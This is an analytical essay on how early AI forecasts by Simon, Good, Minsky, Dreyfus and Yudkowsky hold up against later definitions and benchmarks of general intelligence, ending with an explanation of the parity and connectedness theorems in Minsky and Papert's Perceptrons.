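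The forecast about psychology seems much less bold when a few words are left out. In the Conversable Economist's extracts, theories could take the form of programs "or of qualitative statements", which almost any theory would satisfy. Gigerenzer and Goldstein give the full wording, "qualitative statements about the characteristics of computer programs". That was a bold forecast, and most psychologists in 1967 were not writing theories of that kind. Yet according to Langlois (2002), in *Cognitive Comparative Advantage and the Organization of Work*, Simon maintained in a 1994 interview that all his predictions had come true except the one about chess, which was off by a factor of four. That is hard to accept, since no computer had discovered an important new theorem by 1967 either.

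In a 1960 essay on whether machines would manage the corporation of 1985, Simon forecast that within twenty years machines would be capable of "doing any work that a man can do". He also expected people to keep a comparative advantage in many jobs, such as operating earth-moving equipment and serving customers face to face. Muehlhauser takes this expectation as a reason to doubt that Simon meant human-level AI.

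That reading seems mistaken, because comparative advantage is about who is relatively better at a task. In an example of Simon's that Langlois quotes, computers are a hundred times faster than executives at investment decisions but only ten times faster at handling employees' grievances. An hour of computer time then saves executives 100 hours of work on investments or 10 hours on grievances. A firm with limited computer time will spend it on investments and leave the grievances to people, even though the computer is better at both. Simon's remark therefore limits what he expected to happen to jobs, but does not weaken his claim about what machines could do. That claim was wrong because the machines of 1980 could not do people's jobs, not because people still had them.

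Simon qualified his view of machines elsewhere in the essay. He would be surprised if duplicating the brain's problem-solving took more than a decade, but he thought that engineers were "much further from replacing the eyes, the hands, and the legs". Langlois finds that the essay's predictions hold up remarkably well. They were a good guide to the kinds of work that people would keep until 2002, but they were too optimistic about how soon machines would duplicate human thought. Langlois himself remarks that nobody remembers the 1970s for computers that did so.

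### Good and Minsky

Good set the most demanding standard, defining an "ultraintelligent machine" in 1965 as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". A machine that outperformed everyone at mathematics, chess and medicine but wrote mediocre novels would not qualify. Good did not require an ultraintelligent machine to have feelings. He had answered the objection that machines could not be motivated without pleasure or pain by arguing that homing missiles already behave as if they were motivated (Good, 1962).

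He was also unusually willing to give numbers. In 1959 he guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take 20 years, give or take a factor of 1.5, which meant between about 1972 and 1989. This guess was conditional on one being built within a century, which he thought more likely than not. In 1962 he guessed that machines would take over the hardest problems of science in 1978, at a cost of around $500 million, give or take a factor of ten. By 1970 his date for the ultraintelligent machine was about 1994, plus or minus ten years, which was 16 years later than his central guess in 1962.

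All these dates were too early. Still, Good gave margins of error and changed his mind in print, so readers can measure how far off he was. His 1965 article was less definite, saying it was "more probable than not" that an ultraintelligent machine would arrive in the twentieth century. If he meant something like 55%, we can infer little about his judgment from the forecast's failure.

Minsky is harder to grade because he hedged. In 1961, aged 33, he wrote that "within our lifetime machines may surpass us in general intelligence". They had not done so when he died in 2016, but because he wrote "may", almost no outcome could have proved him wrong. In 1967 he was more definite. He was convinced that within a generation "few compartments of intellect" would remain outside the machine's realm, and the problem of creating AI would be "substantially solved". He seems to have pictured intelligence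 as a set of separate fields that machines would enter one after another. This is a lower standard than Good's, since "few" allows exceptions and machines can enter a field without surpassing the people in it. If a generation is 30 years, the deadline was 1997. A computer beat the world chess champion that year, but most compartments of intellect were still beyond any machine, so the forecast failed even by this lower standard.

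### A quotation that Minsky denied

A more extreme forecast is often attributed to Minsky. In the *Life* magazine article *Shaky, the first electronic person*, Darrach (1970) quoted him as expecting a machine with "the general intelligence of an average human being" within three to eight years. It would be able to read Shakespeare, grease a car, play office politics and tell a joke. A few months after it reached genius level, its powers would be "incalculable". This idea of intelligence is broader than Good's because it includes manual and social skills, but it requires only average ability.

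Minsky denied saying it. Muehlhauser found that two historians of AI, Pamela McCorduck and Daniel Crevier, report that Minsky wrote a rebuttal. He also found an interview published in 1997 in which Minsky called the quotation "made up". Darrach was also unreliable on details that others could check. He describes watching the robot Shakey roll down a corridor at about four miles an hour, look into several rooms and push a block off a platform. Bert Raphael, one of the project's leaders, told McCorduck that the laboratory was changing computer systems throughout Darrach's visit and never demonstrated anything for him. Darrach also misspelled the robot's name and called Alan Turing "Ronald".

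Minsky's disavowal of the *Life* quotation is open to some doubt. Muehlhauser did not find a copy of the rebuttal. Minsky later said that his view in 1970 was close to McCarthy's joke that an intelligent system would take "four to four hundred years", but the earliest source that Muehlhauser found for this dates from 1981. The quotation is also not wildly out of character, given what Minsky wrote in 1967. Even so, a judge should leave it out of Minsky's record, because he disowned it and his published words from 1961 and 1967 are enough to judge him by.

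### Moravec's paradox

Most of these forecasters relied on their sense of which tasks are difficult. Schank and Riesbeck explain that early researchers concentrated on chess and theorem proving largely because these were especially hard and so seemed to show intelligence. If a machine could do the hardest things people do, the easy things would presumably follow.

Experience showed roughly the reverse. Reasoning that people find difficult can take very little computation, while seeing, grasping and walking take an enormous amount. This is called Moravec's paradox, after the roboticist Hans Moravec, who explained it by evolution in his 1988 book *Mind Children*. Sight and movement have evolved over hundreds of millions of years, and the brain now handles them without our noticing. Abstract reasoning is recent, and the brain does it slowly and badly, so it feels hard. A computer can therefore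 quickly overtake people at algebra and still struggle, in Langlois's example, to take an egg out of a refrigerator.

The proposers of 1955 could not easily have known how hard it would be to make a machine recognise a face. People can't feel how much work their brains do to recognise one, and hardly anyone had tried to build a machine that could. By then computers had mostly done calculation, which people ordinarily thought of as hard.

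The excuse gets weaker with each later forecast. In 1960 Simon already thought that eyes, hands and legs would be harder to replace than problem-solving. In 1961 Claude Shannon listed pattern recognition among the things that computers found "unusually difficult and cumbersome". In 1962 Good came very close to Moravec's explanation. He pointed out that evolution took billions of years to produce the human baby, and that our ancestors were human for only the last million of them. He suggested that the hardest step might be to give a machine the latent intelligence of a small lizard, even though no lizard can play draughts. Burck (1964), in the *Fortune* article *Will the computer outwit man?*, quoted the researchers Oliver Selfridge and Ulric Neisser on another part of the difficulty. People often don't know how they recognise a pattern, which makes it hard to program a machine to do the same.

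None of these writers knew how large the gap was, and Good thought that getting from the lizard to the baby would mainly take money. But by 1967, Minsky had much more reason than the 1955 proposers to doubt that progress on games and mathematics would carry over to everything else.

### Later definitions

Three recent definitions are more exact than anything the founders wrote. One of them, from the AI researcher François Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills, taking account of what it knew at the start, how much experience it needed and how far the new tasks differ from the old. Suppose that two programs start with the same knowledge and learn to play a new game equally well, one after 10 practice games and the other after 10 million. By this definition, the first is far more intelligent. Chess skill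 alone is therefore weak evidence of intelligence, because programmers can produce it through built-in knowledge or large amounts of practice. Chollet designed a set of visual puzzles, ARC-AGI, to test how well a system copes with tasks it has not seen before.

*Levels of AGI* (2023), a Google DeepMind paper on artificial general intelligence, grades systems by performance and breadth. It counts only non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. A "competent" AGI does at least as well as the median skilled adult on most of these tasks. A system at the top level, "superhuman", outperforms every human, which makes it close to Good's ultraintelligent machine.

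*A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks and co-authors, defines AGI as a machine that matches the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It scores machines on ten broad abilities taken from research on human intelligence, such as reasoning, memory and visual processing, and gives each a weight of 10%. By this measure, GPT-4 (2023) scored 27% and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57%. The method resembles the Dartmouth list of separate abilities but adds scores. Its weakness is that a machine could score 90% while being unable to remember anything new from one day to the next, which would make it unsuitable for most jobs.

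All three definitions leave out all or nearly all manual work. This makes them easier to test, but it also removes the part of Simon's 1960 claim that he thought was hardest.

### Simon's 1960 claim under three definitions

Simon's deadline was 1980, and no machine of that year came close to doing every kind of work a person can do, so his forecast was inaccurate under every definition discussed here. If we drop the deadline and ask whether machines could do this by November 2026, the answer depends on the definition.

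Taken literally, his phrase "any work" includes plumbing and nursing, but the claim already fails on work done entirely at a computer. In the Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, AI agents attempt real freelance projects, and human judges decide whether each result is at least as good as a professional's. Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) that Claude Fable 5.2 succeeded on 41.3% of the projects, the best score up to then.

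DeepMind's "competent" level is easier to meet because it excludes physical work and requires only median performance on most tasks. A freelancer of exactly median ability would match or beat a randomly chosen colleague about half the time. A score of 41.3% is close to that, but the machine may still be far from competent on most tasks, since it could be excellent at some kinds of project and useless at others. Freelance projects are also only one sample of mental work. It is fair to conclude that the level has not been shown to be met, though the best score was 2.5% just thirteen months earlier.

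Leading models now come close to meeting Chollet's definition of general intelligence. ARC-AGI-2 consists of puzzles in which the solver must infer a rule from a few examples. In May 2025, Chollet and colleagues reported that OpenAI's o3 scored 3% on it. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8% in November 2026. ARC-AGI-3 puts the player in unfamiliar interactive environments without instructions. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, people could solve every environment and the leading models scored under 1%. By November, according to results that Zvi Mowshowitz collected in two newsletters that month, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% and Astra 70.3% on the standard setup, and Astra scored 100% on a setup adapted for OpenAI's models. So the verdict depends partly on whether the software that engineers build around a model counts as part of the machine, and an employer would probably count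 it.

Simon was writing about the work machines could do, while Chollet's definition is about how efficiently a system learns. A machine can master an unfamiliar game in minutes and still be unable to repair a boiler, so doing well by Chollet's definition does not show that Simon was nearly right. By Simon's own standard, his claim was false in 1980 and was still false in November 2026.

### Whether critics move the goalposts

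Supporters of AI have long complained that whenever a machine passes a test of intelligence, critics decide that the test didn't require intelligence. In 1979 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter recorded a saying that AI is whatever hasn't been done yet. In the same book he guessed that a program able to beat anyone at chess would have to be generally intelligent. But in 1996, after IBM's Deep Blue had won a game against Garry Kasparov, he said he used to think chess required thought and now realised that it didn't.

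The complaint has some merit. If no result could persuade a critic, the critic is not making a prediction. Many people who now say that chess was always a poor test also did not say so before 1997.

A test is only evidence of the ability that people care about, and they may discover later that it was poor evidence. Deep Blue won largely by searching enormous numbers of positions, and it could only play chess. Simon and Newell had expected success at chess to lead to general problem-solving, and it did not. Hofstadter was right to change his mind about chess, and he did so openly. It would have been unfair to pretend that he had never thought chess important, or to judge the optimists of 1957 by a standard that nobody proposed until later.

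ARC-AGI has had three versions since 2019, but its organisers were not simply reacting to a defeat. They previewed the third in July 2025, when the leading models were still failing most of the second. Optimists can change the standard for success too, as Simon did when he counted all but one of his 1957 predictions as successes. He deserves credit for predicting a computer chess champion, although it arrived thirty years late, but that victory does not also count towards his claim that machines would soon handle every kind of problem that people do.

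## What Dreyfus in 1965 and Yudkowsky in 2008 were criticising

Critics of AI can be as hard to interpret as optimists. Readers still dispute what Dreyfus meant by "digital computers" and what Yudkowsky meant when he mocked neural networks. Nobody can judge whether either man was right until they know what he was criticising.

### Early success, then stalling

According to Brey (2001), RAND recruited Dreyfus through his brother Stuart, a computer specialist there, to evaluate its new AI programme, which Newell and Simon led. The resulting paper, *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (Dreyfus, 1965), was a harsh survey of the whole field. It covered game playing, problem solving, translation and pattern recognition, and reported that early success was followed by unexpected difficulty in nearly all of them.

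Translation was Dreyfus's clearest case. In 1954 Anthony Oettinger produced a mechanical dictionary that converted a text item by item, and many people expected good automatic translation to follow soon. Five government agencies spent about $16 million on the problem over the next ten years. By 1963 Oettinger thought the outlook "grim" for anyone who still hoped for high-quality translation without human help.

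Chess followed a similar course. In 1956 a program at Los Alamos beat a weak player on a six-by-six board. In 1965 Dreyfus wrote that the only improvement since then seemed to be that machines now played poorly on a full-sized board. Newell, Shaw and Simon's program had lost to a ten-year-old novice in 1960. In geometry, Herbert Gelernter's program proved some school theorems, and in 1960 he wrote that hardly any expert would deny that machines would be proving interesting theorems in number theory within three years, but this did not happen. Print readers fared even worse. A 1957 forecast put a device that could read a whole page at a glance two years away. A more cautious estimate in 1959 put a reliable one five years away, but in 1963 Oettinger saw no versatile reader coming.

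Dreyfus made a fair case against extrapolating from early results. He compared researchers who did so to a man who climbs a tree and reports progress towards the moon. But a field can stall for many reasons, including slow machines and too few people. To argue that AI's difficulties were more than a delay, he had to explain what the programs lacked.

### The abilities that programs lacked

Dreyfus thought that people have three abilities that no program had. One was what he called fringe consciousness, the ability to take account of things without attending to each of them. His example was a chess player who, while thinking aloud, first noticed that an opposing rook was undefended and only then started working through possible moves. Newell, Shaw and Simon had themselves estimated that people consider far fewer than 100 positions before a move, so Dreyfus argued that the player could not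 have found the rook by checking every piece and its defenders. In his terms, the player had "zeroed in" on a promising area, whereas programs could only "count out" moves.

People can also tell what is essential in a problem. Newell, Shaw and Simon had described a planning method for logic problems that ignored small differences between expressions and worked on the large ones. The method depended on sorting twelve logical operations into eight essential and four inessential ones. Dreyfus pointed out that the researchers did this sorting themselves before the program started, so they had supplied the insight the program was supposed to explain.

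Dreyfus called the remaining ability "ambiguity tolerance". The logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel had given the example "The box was in the pen", from a story about a boy looking for his toy box. Readers know at once that the pen is a playpen, not a writing pen, because they know how big these things are. Bar-Hillel thought it hopeless to give a computer all the facts that people use in this way. Dreyfus added that people make a meaning only as precise as the situation requires. For example, "Stand near me" means one thing to a child in a crowd and another to a colleague at a nuclear test site.

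Dreyfus generalised the argument with the example of betting on horses. A jockey's quarrel with the owner or a horse's allergy to goldenrod might decide a race. A program could never finish examining every fact that might matter, but if it ignored some, it would occasionally miss the decisive one.

From this, Dreyfus forecast how computers would do at four kinds of mental activity. He expected them to do well at rote association and at simple formal problems, such as tic-tac-toe. He expected them to make only limited progress on complex formal problems, such as chess, and none on activities without exact rules, such as using a natural language or recognising varied and distorted patterns.

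### Programs or machines

Most of Dreyfus's evidence was about programs that searched through explicit possibilities using hand-written rules, but his conclusions were often about a type of machine, the digital computer. He wrote in his summary that significant developments in the two harder groups "must await computers of an entirely different sort", of which the brain was the only existing prototype. He also wrote that the digital computer lacks ambiguity tolerance "by definition", and he recommended "non-digital automata" as the long-run goal.

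Dreyfus extended his criticism from programs to machines by assuming that a digital computer can use only information that someone has made explicit and unambiguous, because it works in separate steps on separate symbols. If that were true, no improvement in programming would help.

Dreyfus did accept, as an exception, that a digital computer could in principle reproduce what the brain does by solving the equations that describe it, since the brain obeys the laws of physics. But nobody knew the equations, and he thought that solving them for even the simplest reaction would take prohibitively long.

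Muehlhauser's narrower reading, that Dreyfus meant only computers running symbolic programs, fits Dreyfus's examples, nearly all of which came from symbolic AI. Muehlhauser also points out that others used such terms loosely, including Shannon, who said in 1961 that pattern recognition and translation might require a different type of computer from any then in existence. But the narrower reading is hard to reconcile with the phrase "by definition". It also conflicts with a 1967 article, quoted in Papert's *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (1968). There Dreyfus explained that he was arguing only that a digital computer could not be intelligent, since the brain is itself an intelligent computer. He was therefore making a claim about machines as well as programs, though his evidence supported only the claim about programs.

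### Papert's reply

Papert's 1968 memo was as combative as the Dreyfus report it attacked. It separated three claims that Papert thought Dreyfus had treated as one: that computers have some limit, that AI had stagnated, and that the limit lay just beyond what programs had already done. Researchers could ignore a limit unless they knew where it was, and Dreyfus thought it was near mainly because he believed AI had stagnated.

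Papert replied that Dreyfus was out of date. Most of his examples came from an anthology of early papers, and the chess program that lost to a child still had bugs. While Dreyfus's 1967 article was in press, Papert arranged for him to play a new chess program by Richard Greenblatt of MIT, and it beat him easily. Papert also argued that a maturing field can look stagnant to an outsider. The pioneers of aviation built and flew whole aeroplanes, while their successors worked on specialised problems the public never saw. Papert's argument is a good reason to distrust an outsider's impression, but researchers could use it to excuse almost any lack of visible results.

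Some of Dreyfus's mistakes were obvious. To explain why checkers was easier than chess, he wrote that one can explore all possibilities in checkers up to twenty moves ahead. Papert put the average number of legal moves at about seven, which gives 7²⁰, or about 80 million billion, possible sequences. A machine checking a million a second would need about 2,500 years to choose one move. Papert allowed that Dreyfus might have meant only that a program can occasionally look twenty moves ahead, but that is also true of chess.

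Dreyfus was also unfair to Simon. He accused Simon and his colleagues of keeping silent about their difficulties with chess and then publishing a misleadingly hopeful article in 1962. Papert pointed out that the article described rules for people to follow, not a chess-playing machine. Four months after the article, the same researchers called existing chess programs mediocre in a paper that Dreyfus quoted elsewhere in his report.

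Papert's most important reply was about explicit information. Dreyfus had argued that if the meaning of each word in a passage depends on the others, a computer must settle every word before it can settle any, and so goes round in a circle. Papert answered with a pair of equations:

x + y = 101
x − y = 99

Neither equation alone determines x or y. Adding them gives 2x = 200, so x is 100 and y is 1. A program can handle the symbol x exactly before it knows the number x stands for. So a machine built from exact symbols can work with incomplete or uncertain information.

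He also imagined a sealed computer that sorts cubes into two stacks. People watching it might find rules that roughly described its choices, but never the exact rule, and conclude that no program could make those choices. They would be wrong, just as we would be wrong to conclude that no program can recognise a face because we can't write down how we do it.

Papert also complained that Dreyfus ignored the size of computers. Even if the programs of the day had reached the limits of their machines, one could still ask whether a machine with a thousand or a million times the capacity would do better. This was an excellent question, and it applied equally to neural networks. But Papert dismissed researchers who hoped that intelligence would emerge from randomly connected, self-organising machines, calling them romantics and classing them with Dreyfus as extremists. He expected an intelligent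 system to need a great deal of knowledge, and therefore far more money and programmers than any project had received.

### Later verdicts on Dreyfus

Later writers have disagreed about how much Dreyfus knew about AI. Muehlhauser got the impression from Pamela McCorduck's history of AI that Dreyfus was badly misinformed, that he argued poorly and that AI researchers were right to ignore him. But when Muehlhauser read the 1965 report, he judged its criticisms of 1960s methods largely correct, "for roughly the right reasons". He also found that AI researchers hardly responded to it and often misrepresented it when they did. Armstrong and colleagues thought Dreyfus seemed very knowledgeable about AI work, though nothing in his background suggested expertise in it.

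These verdicts conflict less than they seem to. Papert found real errors, but many of them were about games, or about research too recent for Dreyfus to have seen. On translation, Dreyfus relied on Bar-Hillel and Oettinger, specialists who had themselves reached gloomy conclusions, so an error about checkers would not make him wrong about why translation had stalled.

Armstrong and colleagues were especially impressed by what Dreyfus said about ambiguity, but they thought he had pushed his conclusions too far. He wrote that the boundary for digital computers "may be near", yet by 2014 they could beat anyone at chess, win the quiz show *Jeopardy!* and translate most passages understandably. Even so, Armstrong and colleagues thought that a reader in 1965 would have been justified in doubting him, because he was an outsider who contradicted the experts and relied mainly on his own judgment.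 Thatrefers to whether readers had reason to trust him at the time, and his case against the methods of the day was still mostly well argued.

Dreyfus's claim about chess fails even on the narrow reading. He wrote that there would "always be games that people can win and machines cannot", because any rule for discarding unpromising moves would sometimes discard the winning one. Deep Blue beat Kasparov using the approach Dreyfus criticised, on a much more powerful machine. It could miss some winning moves and still win, as long as it made fewer mistakes than its opponent.

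Another objection is that Dreyfus deserves little credit for being right, because he always said no. In the discussion under *AI prediction case study 2*, a forum version of Armstrong and colleagues' assessment, one reader compared him to a stopped clock, no better than a baseline that always gives the same answer. The reply was that Dreyfus had also given the right reasons.

Dreyfus also made some optimistic predictions in his 1965 report. He expected progress on simple formal problems, and he predicted that a chess player who chose where to look and left the calculation to a computer would be "a formidable opponent". These were fairly safe predictions, since machines were already good at such work, but someone who always predicted failure would not have made them.

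### Neural networks on digital computers

Taken literally, Dreyfus's claim about digital computers is false. Neural networks running on digital computers translate, recognise faces and hold conversations. These activities all belong to the group for which Dreyfus listed the suitable kind of program as "None".

However, neural networks do these things in a way that supports much of his criticism. He wrote that people learn such activities from examples rather than rules, and neural networks are also trained on examples. He quoted with approval Shannon's guess about a future computer in which no single component would have a simple, easily described function. This describes a large neural network fairly well, except that the network is a program and not a new type of computer. Dreyfus was right that writing out the rules would not be enough for language or vision, but wrong that doing better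 would require a different machine.

Dreyfus should not be credited with foreseeing neural networks. His bibliography lists nothing by Rosenblatt, whose perceptron was by then several years old. He also argued against relying on learning, which is how neural networks later succeeded. Bar-Hillel had said that a good translation program would have to learn about the world. Dreyfus agreed, but added that learning a language already requires the special human abilities, so learning could not solve the problem. Researchers have since trained networks on huge amounts of text without first building those abilities in. This part of his argument was wrong however one reads "digital computer".

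Dreyfus considered two ways of getting intelligent behaviour from a digital computer: writing down the steps of thought as rules, or simulating the physics and chemistry of the brain. A neural network does neither, since its weights come from training and it leaves out the chemistry.

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart later drew a distinction that the 1965 report lacked, between a school of AI that used logic and modelled intelligence as problem solving, and a school that simulated neurons, used statistics and modelled intelligence as learning. If Hubert had criticised only the logical school in 1965, most of his criticism would have stood up well.

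### What Yudkowsky wrote about neural networks

By 2008, backpropagation had been well known for more than twenty years. People often asked Yudkowsky whether he built expert systems or neural networks, and his blog post *Logical or Connectionist AI?* was about that question. ("Connectionist" refers to the neural network approach.) He was unimpressed by both schools. In the disputed passage, he wrote that neural networks had been "failing" to produce real AI for thirty years, and that they were the first amazing new idea to come to mind only because of successful marketing. He wrote "Give me a break" in response to people still selling them as a revolution.

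Many readers of Yudkowsky's 2008 post conclude that he expected neural networks to fail. Its scornful tone supports that reading, and so does his search for a different route to AI. Hardly anyone who admired the post would have gone to work on neural networks because of it. His defenders concede that he misjudged how soon neural networks would succeed.

The wording supports a narrower reading, in which Yudkowsky denied only that neural networks' likeness to the brain was a good reason to expect them to succeed. He put "failing" in quotation marks, explained it as "not yet succeeding", and wrote in the next sentence that he did not think this fact "licenses any conclusions in particular". He added that not every old idea is bad, and gave examples of neural networks that worked. It would be odd to say all this while predicting that neural networks would fail. In *Failure By Analogy*, posted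 the following day, he turned to the argument that they should work because they are like the brain. He thought a network trained by backpropagation resembled a brain about as much as a voodoo doll resembles its victim.

Yudkowsky also objected to neural networks for a reason unrelated to whether they would work. In *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, a 2008 book chapter, he wrote that they had grown more powerful over decades but that their users could not tell how they reached decisions. He wanted an AI that people could understand well enough to trust with great power. He has kept to this view, and in a 2023 TED talk he called modern AI systems "giant, inscrutable matrices".

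Yudkowsky probably had low expectations of neural networks in 2008 but did not forecast their failure. He named no task or date in the passage, so nobody can fairly grade it as a prediction. Low expectations were common at the time, when enthusiasts had little more to show than good results on simple tasks such as reading handwritten digits. He criticised logic-based AI in the same post, so he was fairly even-handed between the two established schools. He was easier on his own preferred approach of working out the mathematics of intelligence first, which had not produced real AI either.

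Yudkowsky's argument about the brain has held up only partly. Neural networks may have succeeded for reasons other than their resemblance to the brain, and the transformer owes little to neuroscience. But the comparison with the brain encouraged people such as Geoffrey Hinton to keep going when results were poor, and it was a better guide to what was worth trying than Yudkowsky allowed.

### Garfinkel's critique and the replies

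Ben Garfinkel, a researcher in AI governance, made a broader case against Yudkowsky's record in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (2022). He thought people were giving too much weight to Yudkowsky's very pessimistic view of AI, and he collected forecasts that had turned out badly. In 1999 Yudkowsky expected advanced nanotechnology by 2010 and thought it would lead to human extinction by default. In about 2001 he thought his own small team might build an AI that surpassed people, probably around 2008 or 2010. In a 2008 debate with Robin Hanson, he argued that a small project could make a sudden leap to powerful AI through a few insights, without much computing power.

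Yudkowsky's position against Hanson is more damaging than his joke about marketing because it was a statement of what he expected. The best neural networks have needed enormous amounts of computing power, and someone who believed that insight mattered much more than computing power would naturally underrate a method that improved so much with larger machines.

Defenders replied that Yudkowsky was about twenty when he made the nanotechnology forecast and had long since disowned his early views. They also objected, correctly, that a list of mistakes is not a track record, although Garfinkel did not offer his list as a balanced sample. In 2017, after AlphaGo Zero taught itself to play Go at a superhuman level using a fairly simple neural network, Yudkowsky had argued that events had gone even further toward his side of the debate with Hanson than he had expected. That is a reasonable point about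 how quickly a general method can overtake human experts, but it does not show that he was right about computing power.

### Whether a later clarification should count

Dreyfus later said that he had never claimed that AI's achievements were impossible. Armstrong and colleagues saw no reason to take this into account, because the 1965 report strongly suggests that progress had a limit. Fischhoff found that people's memories of their own predictions are unreliable. Forecasters also have an incentive to reinterpret their predictions, and if they may explain what they meant after the outcome is known, they can hardly ever be shown to be wrong.

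The case for reading predictions charitably is that people write carelessly, and for readers who share their assumptions. A judge who insists on the most literal meaning will often assess the wording instead of the prediction. Authors also know things about what they meant that nobody else can recover. Armstrong and colleagues themselves tell judges to look for "the most reasonable falsifiable version" of an argument, which may not be the version its author wrote down most often.

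A sensible compromise is for the judge to use a later clarification to find relevant passages in the original text, but not as evidence by itself. A clarification that the original doesn't support is a new claim. The narrow reading of Yudkowsky passes this test easily, because his qualifications appear right beside the words that people quote against him. The narrow reading of Dreyfus passes only in part, because his examples point to the programs of the day but he also argued from the nature of digital machines, and a later explanation cannot remove that argument from the text.

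How much weight a clarification deserves also depends on when it came and whom it helped. Dreyfus's 1967 statement that he meant digital computers deserves more weight than anything he said after neural networks revived, since hindsight could not have shaped it. An admission against the speaker's own interest deserves weight even if it comes late. In 2017 Yudkowsky wrote that he would not have predicted AlphaGo, the forerunner of AlphaGo Zero, and that he had lost money betting against the speed of its progress. A retraction shows that someone learned from a mistake, but the original forecast remains part of their record.

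Dreyfus's quarrel over chess is a good test of the compromise. After Greenblatt's program beat him, a newsletter reprinted the game beneath his remark that no chess program could play "even amateur chess". He protested that he had been stating a fact, not making a prediction. The original text supports him, because the remark comes from a survey of what programs had done up to 1965. But Papert was right to question whether it was only a statement of fact, because Dreyfus had used the weakness of chess programs as evidence that digital computers were near their limits. His protest therefore defends the remark about chess but not the conclusion he drew from it.

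## What the theorems in Perceptrons proved about neural networks

*Perceptrons* should be easier to judge than Dreyfus's report or Yudkowsky's blog post because it states most of its criticisms as theorems, but the usual summary of the book gets those theorems wrong. Lehigh University's library exhibition page, *Perceptrons; an Introduction to Computational Geometry*, is typical. It lists the perceptron's limited ability to solve logic problems, "namely the XOR", as a primary flaw. XOR, or "exclusive or", is true when exactly one of two inputs is on.

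The machine that Minsky and Papert studied in *Perceptrons* can compute XOR, but a single unit fed only the two inputs cannot. The single-unit result has a short proof and would not by itself make the book worth much attention. The unit must output 0 when both inputs are off, so its threshold θ is at least 0. It must output 1 when either input is on alone, so each weight is greater than θ. The two weights together are then greater than 2θ, which is at least θ, so the unit wrongly outputs 1 when both inputs are on.

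### The perceptron and its order

Minsky and Papert kept Rosenblatt's design, in which the detectors (now usually called hidden units) are fixed and training changes only the final unit. In their version, each detector outputs yes or no depending on whether the input has a particular property.

Proving that a perceptron can't perform a task requires some limit on its detectors. Without one, a single detector could compute the right answer by itself. A perceptron with enough detectors can also classify anything perfectly, according to *Minsky & Papert's "Perceptrons"* (2017), a set of online notes on the book. The most important limit in the book is on order. A perceptron's order is the largest number of inputs that any of its detectors looks at, and a task's order is the lowest order of any perceptron that can perform it.

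XOR has order 2. Consider the sum

x₁ + x₂ − 2x₁x₂

where each x is 1 if that input is on and 0 if it is off. The sum is 0 when both are off, 1 when one is on, and 1 + 1 − 2 = 0 when both are on. The three detectors are x₁, x₂ and the product x₁x₂, which looks at both inputs. With a threshold of 0.5, this perceptron computes XOR.

Minsky and Papert were interested in how the order of a task grows as the input gets larger. For some tasks, such as recognizing convex figures, it doesn't grow. A figure is convex unless three points lie in a line with the outer two inside the figure and the middle one outside it. A perceptron can have a detector for each such triple, so convexity has order 3 at most, however large the picture. Papert later said that more than half the book was about surprising things that perceptrons can do.

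### Parity

The parity function tests whether the number of active inputs is odd. XOR is the two-input case. Parity on n inputs has order n, so a perceptron that computes it needs at least one detector connected to all n inputs.

To see why, suppose that a perceptron of order k computes parity. We can rewrite each detector as a weighted sum of products of at most k inputs, as in the XOR formula. Parity depends only on how many inputs are active, so we can also shuffle the inputs in every possible way and average the weighted sums of the resulting perceptrons. The average still gives the right answers, because an average of numbers above the threshold is itself above the threshold. In the averaged machine, all products of the same size have the same weight. Call it bⱼ for products of j inputs. When s inputs are active, s single inputs equal 1, s(s − 1)/2 pairs equal 1, and so on, so the weighted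 sum is

f(s) = b₀ + b₁s + b₂s(s − 1)/2 + …

and this is a polynomial in s of degree at most k. For parity, f must be low at 0, high at 1, low at 2, and so on up to n. It therefore crosses a line drawn just above the threshold at least n times. A polynomial of degree k can cross a horizontal line at most k times, so k must be at least n.

For two inputs, XOR can be written as f(s) = 2s − s², where s is the number of inputs that are on. As s goes from 0 to 2, f rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0, so it crosses the threshold twice, which requires a polynomial of degree 2. Parity extends XOR to more inputs by testing whether an odd number of them are on. It crosses the threshold every time s increases by one, so parity of 1,000 inputs requires degree 1,000. A perceptron whose detectors each look at only 999 of those inputs therefore cannot compute it, no matter how many detectors it has or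 how long anyone trains it.

Allowing detectors to look at all the inputs does not make the problem go away, because the weights become enormous. Minsky and Papert complained that other researchers had paid little attention to this. Suppose that the detectors are products, and that the weighted sum must be at least 1 higher for an odd number of active inputs than for an even number. With three inputs, the simplest solution is

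x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2(x₁x₂ + x₁x₃ + x₂x₃) + 4x₁x₂x₃

and the weights go on doubling as the products get longer. This is the best anyone can do: the weight on a product of j inputs must be at least 2ʲ⁻¹ in size. With 20 inputs, the largest weight is at least 2¹⁹, or 524,288.

The machine also needs 1,048,575 separate products, one for every possible group of inputs. Writing the weights one after another in binary would take about 10.5 million bits. A plain list of the right answers for all possible inputs would take a tenth of that, so it is hard to claim that the machine captures the idea of an odd number.

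Training would also take impractically long. Suppose each mistake changes the weights of the active detectors by 1. The detector for the product of all 20 inputs is active only when every input is on. For its weight to grow from zero to the size it needs, the machine would have to get that one pattern wrong at least 524,288 times. Rosenblatt's supporters could cite a theorem that training eventually finds the right weights if they exist. Minsky and Papert replied that trying every possible setting in turn would also find them, so what matters is how long training takes.

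### Connectedness

Perceptrons are bad at computing parity. They are also bad at telling whether a figure is all in one piece, which is a more natural task for a machine that looks at pictures.

Minsky and Papert first considered detectors that each see only a small patch of the picture. A picture might contain three long horizontal bars, one above another, with a short link at each end joining the middle bar to either the top or the bottom bar. If both links go to the top bar, the bottom bar is cut off. Moving either link to the bottom bar connects all three bars, but moving both cuts off the top bar.

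Suppose the threshold is 10 and the weighted sum for the first figure is 8. Moving the left link has to raise the sum above 10, say to 11, and only detectors near the left end can respond to the change. Moving the right link has to do the same through detectors near the right end. If both links move, each group of detectors receives the same input as when only its own link moved, so the sum rises by 3 twice, to 14. The perceptron then classifies the disconnected figure as connected. Choosing other weights can't help, because the two increases always add up.

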